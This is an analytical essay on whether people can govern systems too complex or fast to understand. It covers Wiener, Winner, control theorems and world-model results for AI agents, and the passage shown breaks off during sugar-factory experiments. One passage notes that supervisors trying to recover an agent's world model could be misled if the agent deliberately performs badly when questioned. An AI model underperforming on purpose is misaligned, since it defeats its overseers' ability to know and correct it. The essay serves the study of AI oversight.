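# Can people govern systems they cannot understand? Complexity, speed and the limits of human control

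## What is the argument that people can govern only what they understand?

Governing a system means keeping it within chosen bounds or steering it toward chosen goals, and being able to change those goals or stop it. Understanding a system means knowing it well enough to say what it is doing and what would happen if someone acted on it. A long-standing argument holds that people can govern only what they understand, and that some of the systems they now depend on are too complex or too fast for anyone to understand in time. Writers have made this argument about computers, cities, financial markets and whole governments, and in recent years about artificial intelligence (AI). Critics answer that people have always run things they did not understand.

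### A warning about speed, and a reply

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. His article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* (Wiener, 1960), gave the argument one of its clearest early forms. Wiener allowed that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build. But a machine that works much faster than its makers can finish its task before they understand how it does it, and their criticism then comes too late to change the outcome. He therefore argued that people's understanding has to develop in step with the machine's performance, so that they can still act on what they learn.

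Wiener's evidence came from a program that played checkers (draughts) on IBM computers. The program gave numerical weights to features of a position, checked its past games to find which weights went with winning, and used those in later play. After ten to twenty hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it. This shows that someone can write every line of a program without foreseeing what it will lead to. It doesn't show, as Wiener concluded, that such machines escape the fully effective control of their makers, because the programmer who loses at checkers can still switch the computer off between moves.

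Wiener's illustrations are better than his evidence, and each involves a different failure. A driver sees a wall ahead and understands the danger, but the car hits it before the driver can react and brake. In the old fable, the sorcerer's apprentice sets a broom to carrying water and cannot make it stop. He sees that the house is flooding but doesn't know the charm that would end it, and he might drown before finding it in his master's library. The owner of a bottle factory sets it to produce as much as it can. The owner could halt production on any day, but learns six months too late that it was time to stop and goes bankrupt with a mountain of unsaleable bottles. Wiener compared that kind of trouble to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which the patient's muscles are sound but the patient cannot stand up because the limbs send back no signals about their position.

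The apprentice does not need to know how enchanted brooms work, and a sales ledger would have been enough for the factory owner. So from the start, the best examples of the argument have depended on particular gaps in knowledge rather than a general failure to understand how the thing works.

Wiener concluded that if people start a machine whose action is so fast and irrevocable that they cannot interfere with it, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want, and not "merely a colorful imitation of it". He added that the same difficulty arises wherever two controllers on very different time scales have to act together, whichever is faster.

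Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who wrote the checkers program, answered Wiener in *Science* that September. In the extract reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insisted that a machine is not a genie, that it has no will, and that, except for the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that has not been put in. He argued that any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's own, or are derived from those by the programmer's rules. His choice of argument is understandable, because press coverage was presenting Wiener as a better-educated Samuel Butler, the Victorian novelist who had predicted that machines would come to dominate their makers, according to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*.

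The reply works well enough against Butler but does very little against the argument from lateness. Near the beginning of his article, Wiener had already quoted and rejected the maxim that nothing comes out of a machine except what went in. His bottle factory does exactly what its owner ordered. The magic in his fables is dangerous because it grants wishes literally: in W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for the death of his son. Wiener was afraid of exactly this kind of obedience in machines. Samuel also in effect concedes the main point in his remark about subsidiary intentions, since a person can lay down rules without knowing everything that follows from them, just as someone can write down the axioms of geometry without knowing all its theorems.

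Samuel's reply is stronger as an argument about control before a machine starts. If whatever the machine does follows from its instructions, people can govern it by choosing those instructions carefully. Wiener agreed, but he and Samuel disagreed about how well people could be expected to choose them.

Two decades later, in draft comments on one of Wiener's older papers, Samuel (1981) still judged fears about automation largely unjustified and wrote of an "almost paranoid obsession" with its dangers. Twenty years without a catastrophe are some evidence for his view, but the machines Wiener had worried about most, those that act on the world faster than anyone can interrupt them, had hardly been tested. Samuel himself reported that computers had so far been used mainly to store and process information, and that the automatic factory was not yet fully a reality.

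### From machines to whole societies

In the 1970s the emphasis moved from the speed of single machines to the complexity of societies. Todd La Porte, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had started a working group in spring 1969 on what he called organised social complexity. Leendertz (2015) reports in *Das Komplexitätssyndrom*, a history of the idea, that police and demonstrators were fighting over People's Park three blocks from the seminar room, and riot gas sometimes drifted in.

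The term "organised complexity" came from the mathematician Warren Weaver, who explained it in 1948 with billiard balls. One can calculate the paths of two or three balls on a table, but ten or fifteen were too many for the methods of the time. With millions of balls moving at random, the problem becomes manageable again, because statistics can describe their average behaviour. Organised complexity lies between the extremes of a few balls and millions. It involves many factors that all depend on one another, too many to follow individually and too orderly to average out. Political scientists of La Porte's generation saw cities and governments as systems of this kind. Herbert Simon, an economist and computer scientist, had been more optimistic. He argued in 1962 that most complex systems divide into parts that interact only weakly, which lets an observer describe them simply, and that only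 a system without that structure might escape understanding altogether. Politicians were even more hopeful. The American vice-president Hubert Humphrey promised in 1968 that the techniques about to put a man on the moon would also clean up the cities.

They did not, and Leendertz finds that the research added to the disappointment. The more closely the social scientists looked, the more complicated the problems seemed and the stronger their impression of losing control became. That impression doesn't show how much control anyone had before.

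La Porte (1974), in *Beyond machines and structures*, stated flatly that existing regulatory institutions begin to malfunction once the organisations that build and run a technology become very large and very complex. His cases fit this claim loosely. Highway departments and the Army's Corps of Engineers courted political allies so as to be left alone, which illustrates power more than anyone's failure to understand. His observation that communities learn what a large project does to them mainly after it is built bears more directly on the argument. By then, undoing the freeway or dam would cost more than anyone will pay. This is the lateness Wiener described, but it occurs over decades and doesn't depend on speed.

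The group's papers appeared in the edited volume *Organized social complexity* (La Porte, 1975), which included a chapter by the political theorist Langdon Winner on complexity and the limits of human understanding. Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977) returned to the theme at greater length. It challenged an old and comforting belief, which Winner found in Thomas Hobbes, that people know best what they have made themselves. Winner agreed that human knowledge keeps growing, but argued that each person commands a shrinking share of it. Specialists know their own parts and take the rest on trust, and the connections as a whole are "no longer comprehensible to anyone". Clerks had once carried out transactions step by step where others could see them, and he thought electronics made matters worse by moving those transactions into sealed boxes. He concluded that it was becoming doubtful whether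 people could steer technological systems towards clearly perceived and widely shared aims.

Winner set out the objections to this argument himself. One was that people can run a garbage disposal without understanding plumbing, and catch a flight without understanding how an airline is organised, so their ignorance should not matter. He replied that such users govern almost nothing, because they have no say in how the systems around them are designed or run, or in what those systems produce. That description seems right, but it concedes that people can use systems without understanding them, and it moves the discussion to a different, more demanding kind of governing. Others hoped that new tools would put the fragments of knowledge back together, but Winner had looked for such tools and found none that did. The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy had promoted general systems theory as a cure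 for specialisation, but by his own account it had become another specialty.

The most serious objection came from the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued that a society does not need anyone to have an overall view. In his account, each agency takes small steps and attends to its own concerns, someone defends every important value, and the agencies coordinate by bargaining. Winner asked what guarantees that these separate decisions add up to something good, and whether they stop doing so beyond some level of complexity or pace of change. He cited the modern city as a place where they often had not. The question was a good one, but Winner did not say how to tell where that level might lie.

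Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, warned of a different consequence in a 1972 article in *Science*. He argued that no human being was responsible any longer for a computer's output, so people had no basis for challenging it. *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (Rosenberg, 1980), a thesis written under Weizenbaum's supervision, quotes this passage and explains how the situation arises. So many people have modified some large systems that these systems can hardly be said to have authors. Users must then either redo the computer's work themselves or accept its output uncritically, and Rosenberg argued that most of them slide from reliance into unjustified trust.

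Rosenberg also argued that whether a system is incomprehensible depends not only on the system but on who is trying to understand it and for what purpose. Winner had mostly passed over this point. An airline's reservation system may be clear to the clerk who uses it all day but baffling to the analyst who has to modify it. So when someone says that nobody understands a system, we need to ask what people are unable to do with it.

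### Recent versions, and a partial dissent

Later versions of the argument differ mainly in their examples. Pabo, a biologist who gave up a tenured post at MIT to study such questions, argues in *Civilization and the Complexity Trap* (2020) that experts understand parts of the world's technical and social machinery but no individual can understand the whole. He adds that it is hard to keep a system stable when no one can track the feedback loops that might upset it. In several of his examples, understanding came late. Analysts took months to explain a half-hour stock-market plunge and recovery in 2010, and some lawsuits over the 2008 collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers ran until 2018. His example of chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerants that caused the ozone hole, supports the argument only in part. People recognized the damage only after the chemicals were in wide use, but early enough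 to introduce substitutes, some of which turned out to be potent greenhouse gases. Pabo would put new technologies through "gating mechanisms" before their release and keep complexity low enough for government to work.

Atreides (2023), in *The Human Governance Problem*, goes further and argues that humanity has already created systems too complex for it to manage, including a moderately sized city. The evidence for this is uneven. The American tariff schedule runs to 4,334 pages, and bills in Congress often approach a thousand. Probably nobody reads everything, but that doesn't show that nobody can govern. For a century, south-western states have shared out 15 million acre-feet of Colorado River water a year, significantly more than the river's average flow. But once somebody has measured the river, calculating the shortfall takes one subtraction. If the states failed to act on it, the reason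 was more likely that they couldn't agree on who should give up water than that they didn't understand the problem.

As a remedy, Atreides proposes an artificial general intelligence with more "cognitive bandwidth" than people have. But if people can govern such a machine without matching its comprehension, the argument is wrong, and if they cannot, the machine governs instead of people.

In the United Nations University's *Rational Opacity* of May 2026, Tshilidzi Marwala resists the argument's conclusion but shares the worry behind it. He accepts that AI systems now produce important public decisions in ways that no one, including their engineers, can fully explain. He also notes that human institutions have always been opaque, with their own biases and rules of thumb, and that AI replaces one kind of opacity with another. The new kind is harder to live with, because a person can question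 and appeal against a flawed human judgment, while a biased algorithm may make millions of decisions a day. He proposes governing the process that produces decisions, through audits that regulators are equipped to carry out and clear rules on who is liable when a system errs. He also proposes using AI to scrutinize AI.

So far, this argument supports governing systems whose reasoning people cannot follow. But Marwala also asks for meaningful explanations for the people a decision affects, and holds that a statistically optimal decision can still be unjust if no one can explain it or answer for it. The demand for explanations is hard to reconcile with his premise that the reasoning does not translate into human terms. His point about injustice concerns legitimacy, which a system could lack even if it satisfied every auditor.

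### The argument in four steps

Put together from these writers, the argument runs as follows.

1. To govern a system, people need timely knowledge of what it is doing and of what their interventions would do.
2. To have that knowledge, the people who govern must comprehend the system.
3. Some systems exceed human comprehension, through their complexity or their speed.
4. So people cannot govern those systems.

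Lindblom denied that the people who govern need to comprehend the whole, since the knowledge can stay scattered among many people who each hold a little. Marwala concedes that some systems exceed comprehension in one sense but doubts that this settles the matter. Pabo and Atreides accept the argument's reasoning but want to change the facts about human limits on which it rests, Pabo by making the systems simpler and Atreides by adding a better mind. A complex system may stay beyond comprehension permanently, whereas people can eventually understand one that is merely fast, so for fast systems the argument depends entirely on the requirement that understanding be timely.

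The argument has a valid form. If governing requires knowledge, knowledge requires comprehension, and people lack comprehension, then they cannot govern. But the conclusion follows only if each word keeps the same meaning throughout. If governing requires only modest comprehension, and people have been shown to lack only a more demanding kind, the conclusion does not follow. The words are vague enough that this shift in meaning can go unnoticed.

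"Comprehend" covers at least five abilities:

- explaining why a system behaves as it does, from its inner workings;
- predicting what it will do if left alone;
- knowing the effect of an intervention;
- having the knack of getting a result without being able to say how;
- noticing when something has gone wrong.

People can often explain or predict what a system does without being able to control it. Astronomers can explain and predict the sunrise but cannot change it. Wiener's apprentice could predict the flood but did not know how to stop it. His factory owner may have known every machine in the building, yet he failed to notice that nobody was buying bottles.

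The word "govern" is nearly as loose. It can mean holding a system within bounds, steering it somewhere, resetting its goals, or stopping it. Stopping a system usually takes the least knowledge, because a person needs to know only where the switch is and when to use it, though some systems, such as an airliner in flight, can't safely just be switched off. To reset a system's goals, a person needs some idea of what else it could do and what the trade-offs would be.

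A driver who knows nothing about engines can still keep her car in its lane, take it where she wants to go, change her destination and park. She needs some skill at steering, a few facts about what the controls do, such as which pedal slows the car, and enough attention to notice a warning light. If understanding the car means being able to explain how the engine turns fuel into motion, she governs it without understanding it, and the second step of the argument is false. If understanding means knowing what the pedals do, the second step is true, but almost trivially. She then does understand the car, so the third step does not apply to it.

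The argument that people can govern only what they understand is stronger when the driver is on black ice. The brake no longer does what it did a moment ago, and she cannot find out in time what it will do now. She has lost the modest understanding that let her predict how the car would respond, and an engineering degree would not restore it. The argument is also stronger if she wants the car to run on a different fuel, because she cannot make that change with the pedals. Someone must then be able to explain the engine, but it need not be the driver if she can find a mechanic and has some way to tell a good one from a bad one.

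So the argument is strong where people no longer know even what their interventions will do, or cannot find out in time, but weak where someone infers that nobody can stop a system just because nobody can explain it. Much of the literature since Winner makes that inference, or at least leaves unclear which argument it is making.

### Control at different levels

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control in a way that allows for these differences. On their account, people are in control if they can set goals that are plausibly attainable but not certain to happen anyway, and then reliably achieve them. So no one controls the sunrise, which will happen regardless, or a fair lottery, which no one can win reliably. Control, they say, requires four things: the ability to set goals and reset them when they fail; a working loop of sensing, deciding and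 intervening; enough different responses to offset whatever disturbances arise; and parts of the system that pursue goals compatible with those of the whole.

The argument does not require the person in control to be able to explain every part. Chin and colleagues give the example of a truck driver who neither designed nor built the brakes, and who can only check them, use them and report them to maintenance when they fail. The delivery company that employs the driver gets parcels delivered by setting routes, constraints and bonuses, without steering the truck itself. Whoever decides does still need to understand the surroundings, in the sense of having a good model of them. The model must mirror how the surroundings behave and capture the features that matter for control, which may be few.

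Chin and colleagues also divide control in this sense into strategic, tactical and operational levels, and one can lose it at a lower level while keeping it at a higher one. The company may lose track of a van for an afternoon and still meet its monthly targets. Chin and colleagues apply this to AI. People might keep control of what they care about, such as a reliable food supply, without directly controlling AI systems. They might also lose control without any AI gaining it, as when fabricated evidence overwhelms the courts.

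The definition lets the people who set a goal judge what counts as attainable, which is a weakness. Suppose the residents of a town have stopped asking for anything their road network does not already provide. They reliably get what they want, yet they look very much like Winner's passive users. Chin and colleagues partly answer this problem by listing giving up on goals, and swapping productive goals for unproductive ones, among the ways of losing control. But to apply that answer, someone must judge whether the residents chose their roads or settled for them, which depends on whether any of them still knew what other roads they could have had.

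## Must a controller contain a model of what it controls?

Since the 1950s, researchers in cybernetics and control theory have proved theorems about what every controller needs, whether it is a person, a machine or an organisation. People who hold that control requires understanding cite these theorems for the first two steps of their argument, that governing requires timely knowledge and that such knowledge requires comprehension. The theorems give some support to the first step but much less to the second, because in several of them "model" means far less than anyone would call comprehension.

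### Requisite variety

The oldest of these theorems concerns the number of different responses a controller needs. W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist who studied the brain as a control system, derived it from a game in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). One player stands for the disturbances and picks a row of a table. The other stands for the regulator, the part that tries to keep things within bounds, and picks a column after seeing the row. The entry where the two meet is the outcome.

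Ashby assumed that no outcome appears twice in the same column. So if the regulator always makes the same move, every change in the disturbance changes the outcome. To get the same outcome from a new row, the regulator has to use a new column, and once it has used every column, the next row produces a new outcome. With r rows and c columns, the regulator can't reduce the number of different outcomes below r/c.

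Ashby called the number of distinguishable possibilities variety, and usually counted it in bits. Two possibilities make one bit, four make two and eight make three. Counting this way turns the division into a subtraction, and the result is the law of requisite variety:

variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses

Suppose an unheated room would settle at one of eight temperatures, depending on the weather, and a heater with a single on-off switch adds four degrees.

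| Heater off (°C) | Heater on (°C) | Better setting | Result (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 18 | on | 18 |
| 15 | 19 | on | 19 |
| 16 | 20 | on | 20 |
| 17 | 21 | on | 21 |
| 18 | 22 | off | 18 |
| 19 | 23 | off | 19 |
| 20 | 24 | off | 20 |
| 21 | 25 | off | 21 |

Eight disturbances have three bits of variety and two responses have one, so at least two bits, or four outcomes, must remain. The best use of the switch leaves exactly four. Reducing that to three would require another heater setting, however well anyone understood the room.

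Whether four outcomes are too many depends on the goal. People who are comfortable anywhere between 18 and 21 degrees need only one switch, while a laboratory that needs exactly 20 degrees would need eight settings. The law also sets only a minimum. A heater that adds ten degrees also has two settings, but it never brings two kinds of weather to the same indoor temperature, so eight outcomes remain however anyone uses it. The responses have to fit the disturbances, and the law doesn't specify which ones do.

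Sometimes the surroundings absorb part of the disturbance before the regulator acts. If thick walls reduce eight kinds of weather to four indoor temperatures, two kinds for each, they have already removed one bit of the disturbance, and Ashby extended his formula to subtract it. He contrasted a tortoise, whose shell stops many kinds of blows without its needing information about them, with a fencer who wears no armour and has to watch the opponent's every move. So one way to cope with a system that nobody can follow closely is to shield whatever matters most from it.

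The law implies that one person can regulate very little. In one of Ashby's exercises, a general faces ten divisions, each with a variety of a million bits a day in its manoeuvres. His ten signallers can bring him 576,000 bits a day, less than 6 per cent of the total, and even with perfect intelligence he could dictate only 360,000 bits of orders. By similar reasoning, Ashby argued that Hitler's supposedly total control over Germany amounted to only one man-power. The arithmetic is right, but it measures control over every detail. A general who only wants to hold a bridge can ignore most of what ten divisions do, and his officers respond to much of the rest without asking him.

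### What feedback can add

In Ashby's game the regulator sees each disturbance at no cost. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, worked out how much such knowledge is worth. They compared open-loop control, in which the controller acts without looking at the system, with closed-loop or feedback control, in which it measures first. A hand brake works open-loop, to take an example from their longer follow-up, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, because it does the same thing whatever the car is doing. They measured uncertainty about the system as entropy, which comes in bits, like variety, but also takes account of how likely each state is. Their theorem sets a ceiling:

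reduction in uncertainty with feedback ≤ best reduction without feedback + information gathered

The heater reaches this limit. If all eight kinds of weather are equally likely, someone who leaves the switch in either position has three bits of uncertainty about the room's temperature. Someone who first finds out whether the unheated room would be below 18 degrees gains one bit of information and can use it to reduce the uncertainty to two bits. A more precise thermometer would not reduce it further, because the heater has only two settings.

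Touchette and Lloyd's own example shows a gap in the first step of the argument. A switch is equally likely to be at 0 or 1, and the controller can leave it or flip it. A controller that can't see the switch achieves nothing, because flipping it from an unknown position leaves it in an unknown position. With one bit of information, the switch's position, the controller can put it at 0 every time. But it wouldn't need that bit if it had an action that brought both positions to 0, as a reset button does. According to the first step of the argument, a controller must know both what its action does and what the machine is doing. Someone pressing a reset button needs to know only what the button does, although deciding when to press it may take more.

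Some systems generate uncertainty by themselves. In a chaotic system, small differences grow from step to step, so the controller must keep measuring just to stop its uncertainty from increasing. The data-rate theorem gives the minimum rate at which it must receive information to do this.

Low uncertainty is only a precondition of control, as Touchette and Lloyd acknowledge. A room stuck at 40 degrees is perfectly predictable, but its temperature is not under control. Both theorems limit what a controller can do without information, but neither requires it to have a model. A controller can have the information that the unheated room would be below 18 degrees without having a model of how the room works.

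### The good regulator theorem

The claim that a controller needs a model comes from a later paper, Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). They set out to show that engineers have no real alternative to modelling a system before trying to control it. In their set-up, disturbances act on a system, a regulator responds, and the system's state and the response together determine the outcome. Their example is a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The bird's angle, the wind and the light vary, the hunter's brain is the regulator, and the outcome is good if the shot hits the bird. For the proof, they count regulation as successful when the entropy of the outcomes is as low as possible.

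The proof starts with a regulator that makes outcomes as predictable as possible. Suppose that in some state of the system it sometimes makes one response and sometimes another, and that the two lead to different outcomes. Shifting the balance between them in one direction or the other would make the outcomes more predictable, so the regulator could not have been the best. All the responses the best regulator uses in any one state must therefore lead to the same outcome. An engineer can keep one response for each state and discard the others without making the outcomes less predictable, which leaves a fixed rule that assigns one response to every state. Conant and Ashby call a regulator with such a rule a model of the system because its actions correspond to the system's states under that rule.

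This result is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. Conant and Ashby point out that the theorem covers only the simplest of the best regulators. A ship's pilot who passes a rock sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right does as well as one who always passes on the left, provided both reach harbour. But the first pilot follows no fixed rule and so is not a model in their sense. They call such regulators unnecessarily complex. Even a fixed rule need not reflect anything about the system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object in *General agents contain world models* that the rule could assign the same response to every state, which they don't regard as meaningful evidence of a model. The measure of success is also odd, since a hunter who misses every bird in exactly the same way has an entropy of zero, the best possible score.

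Conant and Ashby nevertheless concluded that the brain, if it is a successful and efficient regulator, must model its environment. They gave no evidence that real brains meet this condition in the strict sense the theorem requires.

Control engineers have a more exact result, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976. It concerns feedback controllers that completely cancel a lasting disturbance, even when the properties of the controlled system change slightly. In linear systems, where effects are proportional to their causes, such a controller must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance.

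Cruise control on a steady hill, for example, keeps a running total of how far the car's speed has fallen short of the set speed, and opens the throttle in proportion to that total. The total stops changing only when the car is back at the set speed, and by then it reflects the steepness of the hill. This total is the controller's internal model, which represents the disturbance but not the engine. The model covers only steady slopes, so on a hill that keeps getting steeper the car stays a little below the set speed.

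### What a thermostat believes

Researchers in artificial life, who build simple creatures to study how behaviour arises, have produced many agents that do their tasks with no apparent model. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) reconciles these cases with Conant and Ashby's intuition by changing what it means to have a model. It starts with an agent and its surroundings, which affect each other step by step, and a set of acceptable states, such as a room temperature between 19 and 25 °C. The agent is a good regulator if, from some starting states, the two together never leave the acceptable set.

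Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can interpret every such agent as having beliefs about its surroundings. For each state of the agent, the observer lists the states of the surroundings that can occur alongside it while regulation is working, and treats that list as what the agent "believes" in that state. The theorem guarantees that these beliefs change consistently as the agent's sensors register new facts, and that the agent's goal is satisfied whenever its beliefs are true.

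A simple thermostat shows how little a controller's model can amount to. Suppose it turns the heating on when it reads less than 20 degrees and off when it reads more than 24. Suppose also that the room always warms with the heating on and cools with it off, by at most a degree between readings. The room must then be between 19 and 24 degrees while the heating is on, and between 20 and 25 while it is off. So an observer can attribute to the thermostat the belief that the room is in the first range when the heating is on and in the second when it is off, and can describe each switch as a change of belief.

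Both beliefs are true, and the room stays within bounds. But the beliefs differ by only a degree at each end, and the thermostat can't distinguish one kind of weather from another. Any physics of boilers and windows in the observer's account of those beliefs comes from the observer. If someone leaves a window open in January and the boiler can't keep up, the belief becomes false while the thermostat stays on.

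Virgo and colleagues give a doorstop as an extreme case. It has only one state, so the belief that an observer attributes to it can never change, and they call such a model trivial. At the other extreme is a detective, whose beliefs narrow as the clues come in. Because a regulator can fall anywhere between the two, Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that a designer must always begin by building a model.

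Unlike Conant and Ashby's, their theorem applies to every good regulator, though they prove it only for systems without randomness. It applies so widely because its condition is weak enough for a doorstop to meet. People who lose control of a power grid must therefore lack something else.

### Agents that can reach many goals

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked what an agent must have learned if it can reliably reach many goals, rather than just one, as a thermostat does. Their agent operates in a world with a finite number of states. It sees the current state and chooses an action, and each possible next state follows with a fixed probability that depends on both. A model of this world is an estimate of those probabilities. Such a model is much closer to comprehension than anything in the earlier theorems, because whoever has it can work out what would follow from any course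 of action.

The goals are chains of sub-goals, or choices between chains. A maintenance robot may either repair a machine through a series of steps or go and find an engineer. To choose well, it has to compare the chance that the repair will work with the chance of finding an engineer. Two numbers describe an agent's competence. The depth, n, is the length of the longest chains it can handle. The failure rate, δ, limits how far it falls short of the best possible agent, so with δ = 0.1 it succeeds at least 90 per cent as often.

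The proof works by recovering the model from the agent's choices. Suppose a door opens on 70 per cent of pushes. An experimenter offers the agent two goals, to see the door open at most k times in a hundred pushes or to see it open more than k times, and the agent's first move commits it to one of them. A competent agent will choose "more than" if k is 20 and "at most" if k is 95. It switches at a value of k close to 70, so the experimenter can estimate the probability from the switching point. An agent without information about that probability would choose the wrong goal too often to be as competent as the theorem assumes.

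For a transition whose true probability is P, the recovered estimate has an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P at one half and a failure rate of 0.1, the error can be as large as 0.24 at a depth of 11, but only 0.07 at a depth of 101. This maximum shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable and as the chains get longer. Even an agent that fails most of the time must have learned an accurate model if it meets this standard on long enough chains.

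At a depth of one, the formula gives no limit, and Richens and colleagues show why. If an agent's goals concern only the result of its next action, an observer can learn nothing from its behaviour about how probable any transition is, even when the agent is optimal. For example, someone choosing between two levers needs to know only which is more likely to work, and would make the same choice whether both work nearly always or hardly ever.

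Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents that don't meet the theorem's assumptions. They generated a random world with 20 states and five actions, and trained agents on longer and longer records of random moves in it. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee covered none of them. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and quadrupling the goal depth an agent could handle roughly halved the error.

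Even a competent agent may know little about rare events. If the true probability is one in a thousand, the agent with a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.1 could be wrong by almost five in a thousand, so its behaviour is compatible with the event never happening. Good performance on ordinary tasks is therefore weak evidence that a controller has modelled rare disasters. The theorem also assumes that the probabilities never change, so it doesn't cover cases like the driver on black ice.

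The original proof required an agent that sees the true state of its world and never acts at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed both requirements, but the estimates are less precise and the failure rate must stay below one half. The result holds even in a world where every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to the true states. For example, an agent that bets on how often an unseen door will open has to know the probability to bet well, even if it never learns whether it won.

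Cifuentes points out that if an agent's goals referred only to what it observes, an optimal agent might not need to know the underlying world. People often set goals of this kind. A hospital manager with a good model of how staff keep records can hit a target for recorded waiting times, even if the manager has a poor model of how long patients wait.

How rich a model a controller needs depends on how much it must be able to do. A device that holds one quantity within one range, against familiar kinds of disturbance, can manage with a switch or a single stored number. An agent that can take on any of a large family of many-step goals has to know the likely consequences of its actions across its whole world. Governing includes changing the goals, so it requires the richer model somewhere, at least if the new goals are varied and take many steps to reach.

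### Whose model is it?

None of the theorems requires the model to be in a person's head, because they concern the controller, whatever it consists of. Ashby divided the controller's work between a party that sets the target and a regulator that receives information about the disturbances and produces the outcome. If the regulator is perfect, the party that sets the target can have any outcome within the regulator's range without knowing anything about the disturbances. Someone who turns a thermostat from 19 to 21 degrees is in roughly that position. The theorems therefore don't support the second step of the argument, that the people who govern must comprehend the system, since a machine can hold the model instead.

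People may not be able to read the machine's model either. In Richens and colleagues' small experimental world, a full list of the probabilities has 2,000 entries. Anyone could look up a single entry, but a similar list for a city would be far too long to take in. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) set a stricter standard, under which a neural network contains a world model only if a simple function can extract a simplified picture of the world from the network's internal activity. A program could predict every position in a game of tic-tac-toe from a stored table of move sequences, but they think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. A stored table could still pass Richens and colleagues' test, which depends only on behaviour. So a machine can hold all the information it needs to predict its world in a form that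 no one can easily read.

Richens and colleagues are more hopeful. They suggest that supervisors could use their method to find out what a capable agent has learned, because it needs no access to the agent's insides and becomes more accurate as the agent becomes more capable. They leave it to future research to develop methods that work at a realistic scale. The guarantee also depends on the agent pursuing the goals it receives as well as it can. If it performed badly on purpose when supervisors questioned it, the model they recovered could be wrong.

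The person who sets the target also has to find out whether the regulator works. The theorems leave this problem out, because each of them either assumes a regulator that already works or sets limits on what any regulator could do. A householder can tell that a thermostat has failed when the room is cold, without any theory of heating. With a machine that pursues long chains of goals, signs of failure may appear only at the end of the chain, when it may be too late to choose another regulator.

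## Can people control a system they cannot explain?

A thermostat can hold a room's temperature without any account of how the room works. People might likewise learn what to do without learning why it works. Berry and Broadbent tested this in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge* (1984), using two computer simulations. With practice, volunteers became better at controlling the simulated systems but no better at answering questions about them.

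### The sugar factory

In the better known of the two simulations, each volunteer managed an imaginary sugar factory. On every turn, the volunteer chose how many workers to employ and then saw how much sugar the factory produced, trying to reach a set output and stay there. In the other simulation, the volunteer chose how friendly to be towards a "computer person" and tried to make it very friendly in return. Both simulations ran on the same hidden equation. Afterwards, the volunteers answered written questions about what the system would do next, such as how much sugar the factory would produce with 900 workers if it had just produced 6,000 tons with 600.

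In three experiments, Berry and Broadbent varied the help volunteers received. Practice improved volunteers' control of the system but not their answers to questions about it. Explaining the system's principles improved their answers, but improved their control only when they also had to think aloud while they worked, perhaps because this made them apply the explanation to each decision. Thinking aloud without the explanation improved neither. Dienes and Berry (1997), in *Implicit learning*, a review of such experiments, add that many volunteers could not describe how they had done the task, protesting that they were "unable to put it into words".

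This seems to contradict the second step of the argument, that the people who govern a system must understand it. But later experiments with the same factory suggest that this kind of control is modest, and that people had learned more than their answers to the questions showed.

### Why the output swings

Dienes and Fahey, in *The role of implicit memory in controlling a dynamic system*, give the equation, with output in thousands of tons and the workforce in hundreds:

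output = 2 × workforce − previous output + noise

The noise is randomly −1, 0 or +1, and output cannot fall below 1 or rise above 12. The minus sign makes the factory hard to manage, because a high output on one turn lowers the next. The usual target was 9,000 tons, and the experimenters counted anything from 8,000 to 10,000 as a hit to allow for the noise.

The obvious plan, keeping the workforce at 900, does not correct errors in output. A factory already producing 9,000 tons will go on producing 9,000, since 2 × 9 − 9 = 9. But a factory producing 7,000 tons will jump to 11,000, fall back to 7,000, and so on, missing the target by 2,000 tons each turn. The noise makes these swings larger or smaller by chance.

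To steady the factory, the manager has to set the workforce halfway between the last output and the target. Doubling that figure gives the last output plus the target, so once the equation has subtracted the last output, only the target remains. Without noise, the two plans compare like this:

| Turn | Output with 900 workers every turn (tons) | Workforce under the halfway rule | Output under the halfway rule (tons) |
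|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 7,000 | – | 7,000 |
| 1 | 11,000 | 800 | 9,000 |
| 2 | 7,000 | 900 | 9,000 |
| 3 | 11,000 | 900 | 9,000 |

The halfway rule looks perverse to anyone who doesn't know the equation, because a manager whose output is too low has to employ fewer than 900 workers. With noise, even the best possible manager hits the target only about five times in six, because the manager can hire only in hundreds and the halfway point often ends in 50.

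Most people fall far short of that. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, gave the factory to 38 students in Bonn for two rounds of 30 turns. The students averaged 7.6 hits in the first round and about nine in the second, somewhat fewer than Berry and Broadbent's volunteers. Buchner and colleagues also simulated managers who employed 900 workers on every turn, regardless of output. These averaged 10.3 hits, slightly more than the typical student. Five of the students had said that it was important to stay at about 900. A respectable score in this game therefore doesn't show that a person has learned to respond to the factory's output.

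### What practice had taught them

Berry and Broadbent had also found that the people who controlled the system best tended to answer fewer questions correctly. The relationship was weak, as the ten correlations they calculated averaged −0.31 and only one was reliably below zero. Some psychologists nevertheless took it as a sign of two modes of learning that work against each other, one producing knowledge that people can put into words and the other producing knowledge that they can't.

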